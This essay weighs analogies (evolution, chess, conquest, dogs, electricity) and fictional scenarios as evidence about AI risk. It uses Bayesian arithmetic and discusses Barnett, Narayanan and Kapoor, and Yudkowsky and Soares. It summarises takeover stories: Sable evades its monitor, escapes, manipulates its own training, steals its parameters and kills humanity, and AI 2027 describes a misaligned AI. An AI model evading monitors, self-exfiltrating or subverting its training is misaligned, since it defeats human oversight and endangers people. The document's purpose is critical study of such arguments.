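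This redescription is legitimate, but it can make any outcome look like success. If we infer what selection favoured from what people turned out to want, the two will always match. A reader of the same essay agreed with most of its biology and granted that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand, but still thought natural selection a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment. For AI, the relevant comparison is between what the system learned and what its developers intended, which they can write down before training. An AI that learned to please its examiners would have acquired the trait that training rewarded, but its developers would still be unhappy.

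Even if people are only partly aligned with fitness, there is still the question of how bad partial alignment would be in an AI. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir compares current methods to trying to reconstruct Shakespeare's lost works by training a crude text generator on the surviving ones. The generator would do vastly better than a random program but would almost certainly fail. Simplicia asks how much it matters if a plausible approximation isn't exactly right.

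Harms moved part of the way towards Simplicia's view after reading MacAskill's review. He had thought that any imperfectly aligned AI with a real opportunity to disempower people would cause a catastrophe. He now thinks an AI that is close enough to corrigible might refrain, because it would let people keep correcting its remaining faults. Our ancestors never acquired a comparable drive to let natural selection revise their motives, so their history is not evidence about whether such a drive would make partial alignment safe.

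### What one case adds to the odds

Human beings are a counterexample to the claim that selecting for a result always produces minds that want that result, and one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this but argues that it is about as strong a conclusion as evolution can support.

Estimating how often training will fail is harder. Suppose somebody gives a 10% chance that developers will fail to give a very capable AI the aims they intend, which is odds of 1:9. By Bayes' rule, how much evolution's "failure" changes those odds depends on how probable it was in a world where developers will fail and in a world where they will succeed. If it was almost certain in the first case but had only a one-in-three chance in the second, the likelihood ratio is about 3, and the estimate rises from 10% to 25%. But evolution is a blind process working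 through a genome, and it may have had a 90% chance of failing even in the second case. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the estimate rises only to 11%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how disanalogies affect the ratio. If evolution's result is due to something developers don't share, such as its lack of foresight or its need to build every brain from scratch, that result becomes more likely in both worlds and the ratio moves closer to 1. On the evidence discussed here, the lower figure looks more reasonable for someone who already knew that training can have unintended results.

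*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on the evolution analogy to estimating the casualties of the war between Russia and Ukraine from the fact that most wars kill and injure fewer than a million people. That fact might help forecast an unknown future war, but almost any information about the actual one would outweigh it. The essay argues that evolution was perhaps a reasonable guide to AI in 2005 but no longer is, because people can now directly study how trained systems behave off-distribution. That is right about today's systems, but predicting the behavior of much more capable ones is more like forecasting a war's final toll from its first few weeks, when early reports are valuable but the worst of the fighting may still be to come.

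Evolution could become a better guide to AI training if, for example, developers scored systems mainly on whether they succeed at long tasks. Simplicia argues that human motives are only loosely linked to fitness because natural selection gave sparse feedback, favouring some genes over others without specifying the motives. Training on billions of worked examples constrains a system much more tightly. The more developers replace this detailed guidance with a single score at the end of a task, the more training resembles the conditions under which a taste for sweetness could evolve as a proxy for fitness.

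The strength of the analogy also depends on whether AI systems learn without supervision. According to *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, people disagree about whether capabilities or alignment will carry over better partly because they make different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be. A system that kept learning by itself after training, and gained abilities and options that nobody had tested, would be more like our ancestors, whose taste for sugar eventually led to the invention of sucralose. Good interpretability tools would weaken the analogy, since developers who could reliably read an AI's motives would see the equivalent of a sweet tooth before the AI was able to act on it.

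## Competing comparisons with chess, conquest, dogs and electricity

Evolution is one of many comparisons in the dispute about AI. People who expect a catastrophe also compare AI to a chess engine, a conquering army, an alien species, and humans dealing with other animals, while those who expect things to go well compare it to a dog, a child or the electric motor. Most of these comparisons sound reasonable on their own, but they support opposite conclusions.

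### Predicting the winner of a chess game

Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know how a conflict with a superintelligence would end but not how it would unfold, and they defend this claim with an analogy to chess. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, in the book's online supplement, uses the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any person. You can easily predict that it will beat you, even though you can't predict its moves unless you are at least as good at chess as it is.

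A novice can predict that Stockfish will beat them without being able to predict its moves. This can seem paradoxical, because the moves determine the result. If the novice imagines the whole game, using their own best guess for each of Stockfish's moves, the imagined Stockfish plays like a novice and the game is roughly even. The novice should still bet on the real Stockfish, because it calculates many more consequences of the rules than they do. If one of its moves looks like a blunder, the novice has probably misunderstood the position.

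The chess example shows that people can be confident about an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. It is evidence about AI only if the same cause is at work in both cases. Stockfish wins because it is better than its opponents at finding moves that lead to its goal, and a superintelligence would have to be better than people in the same way at finding actions in the world. Even then, chess supports only the conditional claim that such a system would probably get its way if its aims conflicted with ours.

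Yudkowsky and Soares also use Stockfish to explain what they mean when they say an AI wants something. The Lawfare review quotes them as saying that they will describe a program that defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning as "wanting" to win. This use of the word is reasonable, but Stockfish searches only through moves on the board, so it protects its queen but does nothing to stop its opponent from switching off the computer.

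The main disanalogy is that a chess game starts with equal forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) estimates what happens without that equality. It puts AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind developed, at about 3500 on the Elo scale of chess strength, and a grandmaster at about 2500. On this scale, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

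1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 1,000 points, AlphaZero's expected score is 0.997. But if a pawn is worth about 200 points, playing without a queen would reduce AlphaZero's effective strength to about 1500. The gap is then 1,000 points the other way, and the grandmaster's expected score is 0.997.

This is an extrapolation, and a program trained to play from behind would presumably do better than AlphaZero. Still, a large enough disadvantage can outweigh superior skill, and in a conflict with AI, people would start out owning the power stations, the factories and the computers the AI runs on. A pessimist can answer that chess players don't hand over their queens during the game, whereas companies give AI systems money, computing power and access to other machines because it is profitable.

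A stronger player can have weak spots and still win. In the discussion of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a participant mentions composed chess problems a couple of hundred moves deep that people can solve because every move is forced, while programs get lost in the branching possibilities. Stockfish still beats those people in ordinary games. A superintelligence with blind spots could likewise defeat its opponents, as long as they couldn't steer the conflict towards those blind spots.

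The chess comparison also depends on how much of the world resembles chess. In noughts and crosses, any careful child can draw against a perfect player, because extra intelligence soon stops helping. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

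Scott Alexander objected that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the most accurate forecasts possible, so it would be surprising if we had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends more on our tools, including AI, than on our biology, and that trained teams with those tools can get close to the limit set by the available data. They may be right about elections but wrong about other things that matter. An AI might gain enough power from one activity that resembles chess, such as finding flaws in software, even if the rest of the world doesn't resemble it.

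### Aztecs, aliens and monkeys

Yudkowsky and Soares use the conquest of Mexico to explain why they can't name the weapons a superintelligence would use. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they guess that it would attack with technology people didn't know was possible. They say this has usually happened when groups with different levels of technology met: "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns."

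The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs illustrates well how the weaker side can fail to see what is coming. Using it as a precedent for defeat assumes that the Aztecs lost because of superior technology, which is only partly true. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, but many thousands of Indigenous allies fought beside them, and smallpox killed a large part of the capital's population before it fell in 1521. The allies may make the precedent more worrying, since an AI could also recruit people who have quarrels with others. But to know what usually happens when a technologically stronger society meets a weaker one, we would have to count such meetings. In southern Chile, for example, the Mapuche kept Spain out of most of their territory for over two centuries.

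The main difference is that the Spaniards came from an independent society with its own ships, weapons and supplies, while an AI would start out on computers that people own and power. The conquest is also a better precedent for losing control than for extinction. The conquerors wanted labour and tribute, and more than a million people still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared building superhuman AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever, though he said it was "not exactly like" that, but "sort of like that". The comparison works if beings with greater abilities and their own aims tend to escape the control of weaker ones. It can't be evidence that they do, because nobody has met such aliens. Like the parable of the nests, it draws on what readers already believe, and it differs from AI in the same main way, since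 nobody trained the aliens.

Humanity's treatment of other animals is a real case, and it is closer to the book's title. The shared cause would be that a more intelligent species takes land and materials for its own purposes, and other species suffer as a side effect, although nobody hates them. Transformer's reviewer objected that humans keep monkeys around, and a reader replied that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species. The reader argued that people have valued lumber and farmland above the monkeys' habitats, despite the efforts of a few conservationists.

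The reply shows that indifference can do enormous damage, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Most of those endangered species still exist, whereas the book predicts that everyone will die. Monkeys have survived partly because some people like them and partly because nobody has yet found a use for every forest. An AI might not like us, and if it were far more capable than we are, it might find a use for every place we live. The record so far better fits a future in which people survive in smaller numbers and have no say in what happens, which would still be a catastrophe. The main disanalogy is that AI developers have at least some influence over what AI systems want, while monkeys had none over what humans came to want.

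### Dogs, children and the population of Mars

Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, an analogy she borrowed from an art podcast. The animal may be charming, but it could tear your face off when it grows up, however well you raise it. In 2024, Matthew Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever, which would suggest a happier outcome.

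Dogs are gentle because people bred them for it over many generations, and AI developers also select for the behaviour they want. Barnett thinks the chimpanzee comparison has a serious weakness, because hardly anyone breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour. A critic answered that choosing the retriever was more selective than choosing the chimpanzee, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. Barnett replied that one can find reasons against using either animal. A more important problem with the dog comparison than the rarity of domestication is that no dog has ever become more capable than its owner, so the friendliness of dogs has never been tested in the situation that worries people about AI.

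Children sometimes become more capable than their parents, and most don't turn on them. But children's values don't come from upbringing alone, because upbringing builds on dispositions they are born with, such as a need for affection. An AI may lack these, so the same upbringing could have a different result. One critic thought that Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two researchers who are optimistic about alignment, relied on the comparison between AIs and children without defending it. On the critic's reading, they treat aligning an AI as similar to aligning a human, but easier because developers have full access to the system's parameters. That access is an advantage over parents, but developers can use it to supply any missing dispositions only if they know which changes would produce them.

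Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison works only if the danger is many steps away and leaves plenty of time to respond. It therefore depends on a forecast of timing, which someone who expects superintelligence soon has no reason to accept. The main difference is that several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, whereas nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. Russell has revised the comparison so that humanity plans a move to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

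### Electric motors and factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI to electricity and the internet has much more evidence behind it. They introduced it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe even these two technologies as normal, and contrast this view with treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

The best evidence comes from factories. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains that electric motors, developed in the late 1800s, didn't transform factory production until about fifty years later. A factory owner gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which meant redesigning the equipment. Machines then no longer had to line up along a central power shaft, so the owner could rearrange the whole building.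 An International Monetary Fund (IMF) article (2025) similarly predicts that AI will require new kinds of organisation and ways of working, as steam, electricity and computing did.

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separates four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, early users adopt the products, and people and organisations adapt. Each has its own obstacles, and progress at the first stage doesn't remove those at the last. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the problems caused by failing to modernise have become obvious. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

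The shared cause is that a technology changes society only as fast as people reorganise their work around it. The main disanalogy is that a sufficiently capable AI might redesign a factory itself, which an electric motor can't do. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* adds that when machines replaced muscle power, people's main contribution became their brainpower, and it isn't clear what they will contribute when machines replace that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on an AI's power, such as laws and institutions, lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. That is plausible for an AI that follows the law, but less so for one that is trying to get around it.

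Slow change can also end badly. Roots of Progress quotes an 1860 American agricultural census on the "extraordinary increase in the number of horses", which railroads had encouraged. Horse numbers collapsed in the following century, once engines could do the rest of their work, although an observer in 1860 could have concluded that engines posed little threat to horses.

The comparison with electricity is mainly about the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about economic effects and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can consistently accept one set without the other. On safety, they argue that people can keep control of AI systems without first aligning them, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The fifty years it took to rearrange factories are not evidence for that claim. Factory owners had to choose to install motors, but an AI that had escaped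 human control wouldn't need anyone to adopt it, though it would still need electricity and hardware.

In a later guide clarifying their thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, because readers took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They kept the word to contrast their view with the view that AI is exceptional. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, sees the choice of word as at least partly rhetorical. In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk objects that something on the scale of electricity still seems pretty abnormal. Narayanan stands by the comparison and expects the effects to take decades, not months or years.

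Others draw different conclusions from electricity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a G20 meeting that refusing AI would be about as bad an idea for a country as refusing electricity a century ago. *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, a column in The Citizen, accepts the comparison but uses it against him. It argues that AI needs strict regulation because electricity comes with circuit breakers, licensed electricians and compliance certificates. Narayanan, Altman and the columnist each apply a different feature of electricity to AI, so the comparison can't be good or bad in general.

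### Barnett's case against risk analogies

Barnett made his remark about the golden retriever in a broader attack on analogies, published the year before he co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. He collected ten examples from discussions of AI risk, including Russell's aliens, Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice and AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons. In another, the podcast host Rob Wiblin compared predicting future AI to predicting how octopuses will think before any exist, when we can study only their ancestor, the sea snail.

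Barnett thinks that people constantly mistake such comparisons for arguments and that speakers often intend them that way. A vivid comparison makes it seem that the speaker has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave, even if no such model exists. Listeners may form a detailed but false picture, whether or not the speaker intended it.

He also objects that speakers choose comparisons for the image they evoke, without looking for the most natural one. He accepts that comparing an AI to a chimpanzee can show that misalignment is logically possible, but he sees no strong reason to prefer a chimpanzee to a retriever for showing that it is plausible. He asks why people who want to show that an AI might acquire unintended goals compare training to evolution rather than to a person's learning over a lifetime.

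Barnett says people who worry about AI rarely defend their own choice of comparisons, although they readily criticise ones they dislike. Cotra, for instance, pointed out that Google Maps is a poor comparison because programmers wrote the code that determines what it does, whereas nobody writes an AI's behaviour that way. Barnett agrees with her and wants people to examine the comparison with chimpanzees just as strictly. He also recalls getting much more resistance on LessWrong for comparing AI to domesticated animals than he thinks he would get for comparing it to aliens.

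Barnett accepts analogies that explain an unfamiliar concept or convey how the speaker pictures something, as long as nobody treats them as arguments. He also accepts past cases as members of a reference class, the set of cases we compare a new one to when estimating its probability. But he considers this a weak form of argument until someone has deliberately searched for all the relevant cases, including those that don't fit the preferred analogy. Mostly, he wants people to stop relying on analogies and give detailed arguments about how AI systems work.

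A common reply is that nobody can reason about a technology that doesn't exist yet without comparing it to something. A critic noted that Barnett himself relied on what he called a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Extrapolation requires choosing which trends to extend and whether to extend them in a straight line, and Barnett hadn't given a model that justified his choices. Barnett answered that his point about analogies didn't depend on having a model ready. That is fair, but it means he was recommending a kind of argument he had not yet provided.

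Others defended past cases as evidence. One commenter agreed that evolution differs from AI training in meaningful ways, but thought it a mistake to discard a major source of evidence about how intelligence arises. This is a good answer to anyone who would reject such cases entirely. But Barnett accepts them if the search is thorough, so the commenter's point doesn't address his complaint about how cases are selected.

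Barnett expected AIs to be "born directly into our society", to fill "human-shaped holes" in it, and to provide friendship to hundreds of millions of people. A critic said this picture sounded reassuring only because it implicitly compared AIs to children. The same friendships would have sounded alarming, the critic argued, if Barnett had begun by describing AIs as incomprehensible minds trained on large amounts of data about manipulating people. The critic thought a hidden analogy was worse than an open one because readers may mistake it for a technical argument and not see what they need to challenge.

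Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage as evocative, not as an argument, and he made the label more explicit. This answers the charge that he broke his own rule, but the critic's general warning still holds because much of the technical vocabulary consists of comparisons. "Reward" in AI training, for example, is a number that a program uses to adjust parameters, and it need not resemble anything a person would enjoy. A comparison is only an illustration if it can be restated in something like computer code, as one researcher who agreed with Barnett said he could do with each of his own.

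Another commenter thought Barnett was criticising the wrong thing. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, and it would be silly to object that the two are very different overall. We should ask what point the speaker is making and whether the likeness supports it. This test agrees with Bartha's account of analogy, and it means Barnett can't dismiss the comparison with aliens just because nobody has met any.

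One commenter defended comparing AI to aliens, arguing that familiar comparisons are more likely to cause overconfidence. "Alien" mostly conveys that we don't know what to expect, the commenter said, while comparing future AI to today's language models encourages people to assume that present patterns will continue. Barnett doubted this because the word "alien" makes him think of Hollywood creatures bent on extermination. The commenter agreed with him that people resist some comparisons more than others, and explained that people have limited time and mostly criticise bad arguments for conclusions they reject, especially when accepting the wrong conclusion could be fatal. The commenter admitted that this isn't ideal, and a community that behaves this way will keep its own bad arguments for longer than other people's.

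### What selection does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a comparison picked at random has a 60% chance of supporting a hypothesis about AI if the hypothesis is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. A listener who hears one supporting comparison, picked at random, should use a likelihood ratio of 2, which again raises a prior probability of 30% to 46%.

Now suppose that the speaker privately considered five comparisons and would have mentioned any one that helped. What the listener has learned is only that at least one of the five was favourable. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one favourable result in n attempts is

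1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. With five attempts the chances are 99% and 83%, so the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the listener should move from 30% only to 34%.

| Comparisons the speaker considered | Chance of a favourable one if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A 30% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 46% |
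| 2 | 84% | 51% | 1.6 | 41% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% | 1.2 | 34% |
| 10 | over 99% | 97% | 1.03 | 31% |

If a speaker was certain to find a supporting comparison whether or not their claim was true, hearing it gives the listener a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and no reason to update. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to optimists, who add little by comparing AI to golden retrievers if they would have found a reassuring comparison anyway.

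Reporting the unfavourable comparisons can restore much of the lost information. In the same example, each unfavourable comparison has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If the speaker reports that three out of five were favourable, the combined ratio is about 2.6 and the estimate rises from 30% to 53%. If only one was favourable, the combined ratio is about 0.21 and the estimate falls to 8%. A listener who heard only about that one would have raised their estimate when they should have lowered it. This is the best reason for the thorough search Barnett asks for.

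How a speaker selected an analogy matters less when listeners can check for themselves how the two things are connected. If someone explains why factories were slow to electrify and shows that companies using AI face the same obstacle, listeners can examine that obstacle, and it matters little how many other technologies the speaker considered. Selection is mainly a reason to discount comparisons that come without an explanation, such as the remark that AI is like a lion cub.

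### Choosing a reference class

AI could be classed with powerful new technologies, with more capable groups that meet less capable ones, or with minds shaped by selection. These classes suggest very different probabilities of disaster. People can keep answering one class with another, which participants in this debate call reference class tennis. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's argument suggested that a class is good to the extent that it is uncontroversial. In that participant's view, people who find themselves trading reference classes are using analogies, and should move on to relevant similarities and differences, or better still to models.

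Agreement on a reference class is a useful sign, but like-minded people can agree on a bad one. The members of a better class share the cause that is supposed to produce the outcome. Someone also has to count all the members, and should preferably choose the class before looking at the results. Economists face this problem too. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good comparison for AI because it helped economists understand why computers took so long to raise productivity. But he would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive, and to the computing boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded disappointingly early.

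Past technologies are flawed evidence about extinction because, although none has killed everyone, nobody would be around to record one that had. They are much more informative about how quickly companies adopt new tools, since both fast and slow cases leave records. It therefore makes sense to use different reference classes for different parts of the problem. Electrification is relevant to the speed of adoption, chess to whether a much more skilful opponent wins from an equal start, and conquest to whether a small force with better technology and local allies can take over a society. None of these classes provides much evidence about what an AI will want. Where several classes fit the same part, a forecaster can estimate the probability from each and report how far the estimates differ. Zach Freitas-Groff did something like this for AI takeover in a prize-winning essay.

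Narayanan and Kapoor say they have joined several efforts to agree on indicators that could decide between their view and that of *AI 2027*, which forecasts superintelligence soon. They are also developing a way to detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion could turn out false, and they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

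Proponents of the "AI as normal technology" view say that a new breakthrough in capabilities shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They decline to give the *AI 2027* team a scenario for 2035 or 2045, because they think such forecasts are meaningful only within the other side's worldview. The two sides even disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now. One reader asked what could ever refute the thesis if both fast and slow adoption, and both small and large harms, count as normal. The chess comparison has a similar weakness, since someone who predicts only the result of a game gives observers little to check before it ends.

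The same reader also asked what happens if AI reduces the organisational obstacles that are expected to make change slow. This would be a fair test of the comparison with electricity, because those obstacles are supposed to delay AI's effects as they delayed those of electric motors. If companies that use very capable AI still need decades to reorganise, the comparison will have led to a correct prediction. If AI systems reorganise companies themselves in a few months, Narayanan and Kapoor will have lost their main reason for expecting slow change. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that test of economic predictions, but slow adoption by companies wouldn't reassure them about a superintelligence that could act without being adopted.

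## Fictional scenarios of AI takeover as evidence

People who compare AI to a chess engine or a conquering army don't have to say how a takeover would happen. Two groups of writers have tried to describe one from beginning to end. Yudkowsky and Soares offer their story as an illustration, while *AI 2027* presents its story as a forecast.

### Sable

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. In Scott Alexander's summary, from his review on Astral Codex Ten, Sable becomes much smarter when it runs on more processors at once, for reasons Galvanic doesn't fully understand, and the company uses all its processors to run Sable on hard mathematical problems. Galvanic forbids Sable to improve itself, has a smaller AI watch for signs that it is trying to, and plans to release only a much weaker version to consumers.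 But while working on the problems, Sable drifts into a new way of thinking that the monitor doesn't catch, and decides to improve itself and escape. It then manipulates its own training so that the consumer version will share this aim.

After the release, some copies of Sable find each other, steal Sable's parameters and rent computers with stolen cryptocurrency. They acquire robot factories, laboratories and human helpers, some of whom think Sable is their boyfriend. Sable can't kill everyone yet because nobody would be left to maintain the data centres. Instead it releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but a month later gives each infected person an average of twelve kinds of cancer. People give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures and let barely supervised AI replace the lost workers. Eventually Sable works out how to make itself superintelligent without losing its aims,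 and no longer needs people. It either kills them directly or they die as a side effect of what it does, for example because waste heat from its factories has boiled the oceans.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they chose this plot because it is plausible and easy to write, and that every detail is another opportunity to be wrong. They set it close to the present for the same reason, not because they are sure events will start soon. The story is meant to tie together the arguments in the first part of the book, which "ultimately carry the case". They would have liked to write ten stories, or a hundred, and they sketch three other openings. In one, nobody makes a breakthrough, and people keep patching small problems until, on an ordinary Tuesday, AI systems working together become able to take over.

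The Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also slow on purpose. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that an immediate leap to superintelligence would have been "entirely plausible", but that readers would have found it less believable. Someone who doubts that an AI could rapidly improve itself can therefore still follow most of the plot, although it begins with a sudden jump in ability. The book's website makes a stronger claim about the ending, which it describes as an "actual best guess" about what is physically possible, but this is not an estimate of how likely the ending is.

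### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aim for "predictive accuracy". They wrote the scenario one period at a time, using trends, war games and expert advice, then discarded that draft and started again. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His co-author Scott Alexander also reviewed Sable.

In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each of which speeds up work on the next. By March 2027 one of them writes code better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By September a successor makes about a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week, and researchers find evidence that it is misaligned. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and in 2030 its AI kills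 almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain restricts the system and builds safer ones, and humanity survives, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

The dates caused some confusion, so the authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI. The year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving was later, because they also gave substantial probability to a long run of years after 2027.

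*AI 2027* predicts revenue and test scores on a schedule, so anyone can compare its predictions with the real figures. The Sable story can't be checked this way because it has no schedule.

### Yudkowsky's own warnings

Yudkowsky himself made some of the best objections to this kind of evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that people who hear about advanced AI bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* and then reason as though the films were records of real events. A screenwriter chooses events that make a good film and has to decide what happens next, while a forecaster can divide the probability among several outcomes or admit to having no idea. Even people who know a film is fiction can be misled, because the film can still determine which possibilities they think of first.

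There is nothing wrong with writing a story about AI, but readers make a mistake if they become more confident in a conclusion after reading one without having learned any new reason to believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the danger feels much more real to some people once they have vividly imagined a particular path to ruin. That feeling may help people who already accept an argument's premises take the argument seriously, but it is not evidence by Yudkowsky's 2007 standard.

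Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the problem in a 2008 chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, which drew on experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

### The conjunction fallacy

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed that people often judge otherwise and named the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

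They tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in 1983. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters thus rated the more detailed story more than three times as likely, even though it could not happen without the simpler one also happening. Similarly, their average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption was 0.22%, but 0.36% when the question also included a dramatic rise in oil prices.

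Some critics think people in such experiments merely interpret the wording differently from the psychologists. That is harder to believe of another test, in which 125 students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Tversky and Kahneman rolled it 20 times and paid students $25 if their chosen sequence appeared. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, so it could appear only if the shorter one did too. Still, 65% of the students chose the longer sequence, presumably because it looked more like what a mostly green die would produce.

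No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The experiment also can't show which group was closer to the truth. People asked only about diplomatic relations may have given too low a figure because they couldn't think of anything that would cause a break. The other version supplied a cause by mentioning Poland. A scenario about AI can likewise correct an estimate that was too low for lack of imagination, or inflate one that was reasonable. Either way, the reader finds the outcome easier to believe. It helps to estimate the chance of the general outcome before reading the story, and then to ask what the story has added.

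### Ten steps and ten routes

Suppose a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

though each step on its own looks likely. Readers tend to judge a plot by whether each step seems believable, so they can easily overestimate it.

The usual reply is that a story is one sample of many possible routes to the same place. If there are ten independent routes to disaster and each has only a 5% chance, then the chance that at least one of them happens is

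1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.401, or about 40%

Yudkowsky reported in a 2008 chapter that people overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90% likely, will all happen (about 48%), and underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events, each 10% likely, will happen (about 52%). He put human extinction in the second group because it could happen in many ways.

The first calculation gives the probability of that exact story, which is the probability of disaster only if disaster requires every step. Sable could win without the cancer virus, for instance, so doubts about the virus barely affect the book's thesis. The second calculation applies when any one route would be enough for disaster and the routes fail independently of each other.

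Dependence between the steps can change both answers a great deal. If we know only that each of ten steps has an 80% chance considered by itself, the chance of all ten could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be very capable, with a 98% chance at each step, or less capable, with a 62% chance at each. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of all ten is about 41%, rather than the 11% it would be if the steps were independent. If the early steps go well, the AI is probably the more capable kind, so the later steps are more likely to go well too.

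Forecasters can forget that passing one stage may make passing the next more likely. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump's win can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his odds in the fourth should be higher. Yudkowsky has called this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Sceptics about AI can make it too, by multiplying doubts about when superhuman AI will arrive, how quickly it will spread, and when it could overpower people. Alexander considers chaining assumptions like this a reasonable reply to the case for danger, but he thinks it is hard to choose figures that leave less than a 5% to 10% chance of the full nightmare within a decade.

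Dependence usually works the other way for routes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence will have aims that conflict with human survival. If it does, each of ten routes to killing everyone has a 50% chance of working. Otherwise, the AI has no reason to try any of them, and none happens. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens is only about 10%. Ten routes at 5% each can give a total chance anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how the routes are related.

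Yudkowsky and Soares reply that when nearly all paths lead to the same endpoint, the endpoint is predictable. But all their paths require that somebody builds a superintelligence, that its aims conflict with ours, and that people fail to correct it in time. If each of those conditions had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 51%, and adding more paths could never raise the chance of takeover above that. With ten independent paths, each having a 5% chance of leading to takeover once the three conditions were met, the total would be about 21%.

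A hundred stories about viruses, robots and hacking would therefore do little to persuade someone who doubts a condition they all share. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed story. They say optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Many of their critics think alignment really will be easier than the book claims, so the two sides would again be arguing about chapter 4.

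### Objections to the two plots

Alexander's main complaint about Sable is the new technique that lets it become smarter by using more processors at once. He doesn't find this especially implausible, but he calls it a deus ex machina because it turns a world of many gradually improving AIs into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. MIRI and the moderates disagree about whether that would happen. He argues that the authors should defend the technique at length if they think it is likely, and that otherwise they seem to have rigged the story in their own favour. He also dislikes the dramatic twists, because each gives readers another chance to think that the story "sounds kind of crazy".

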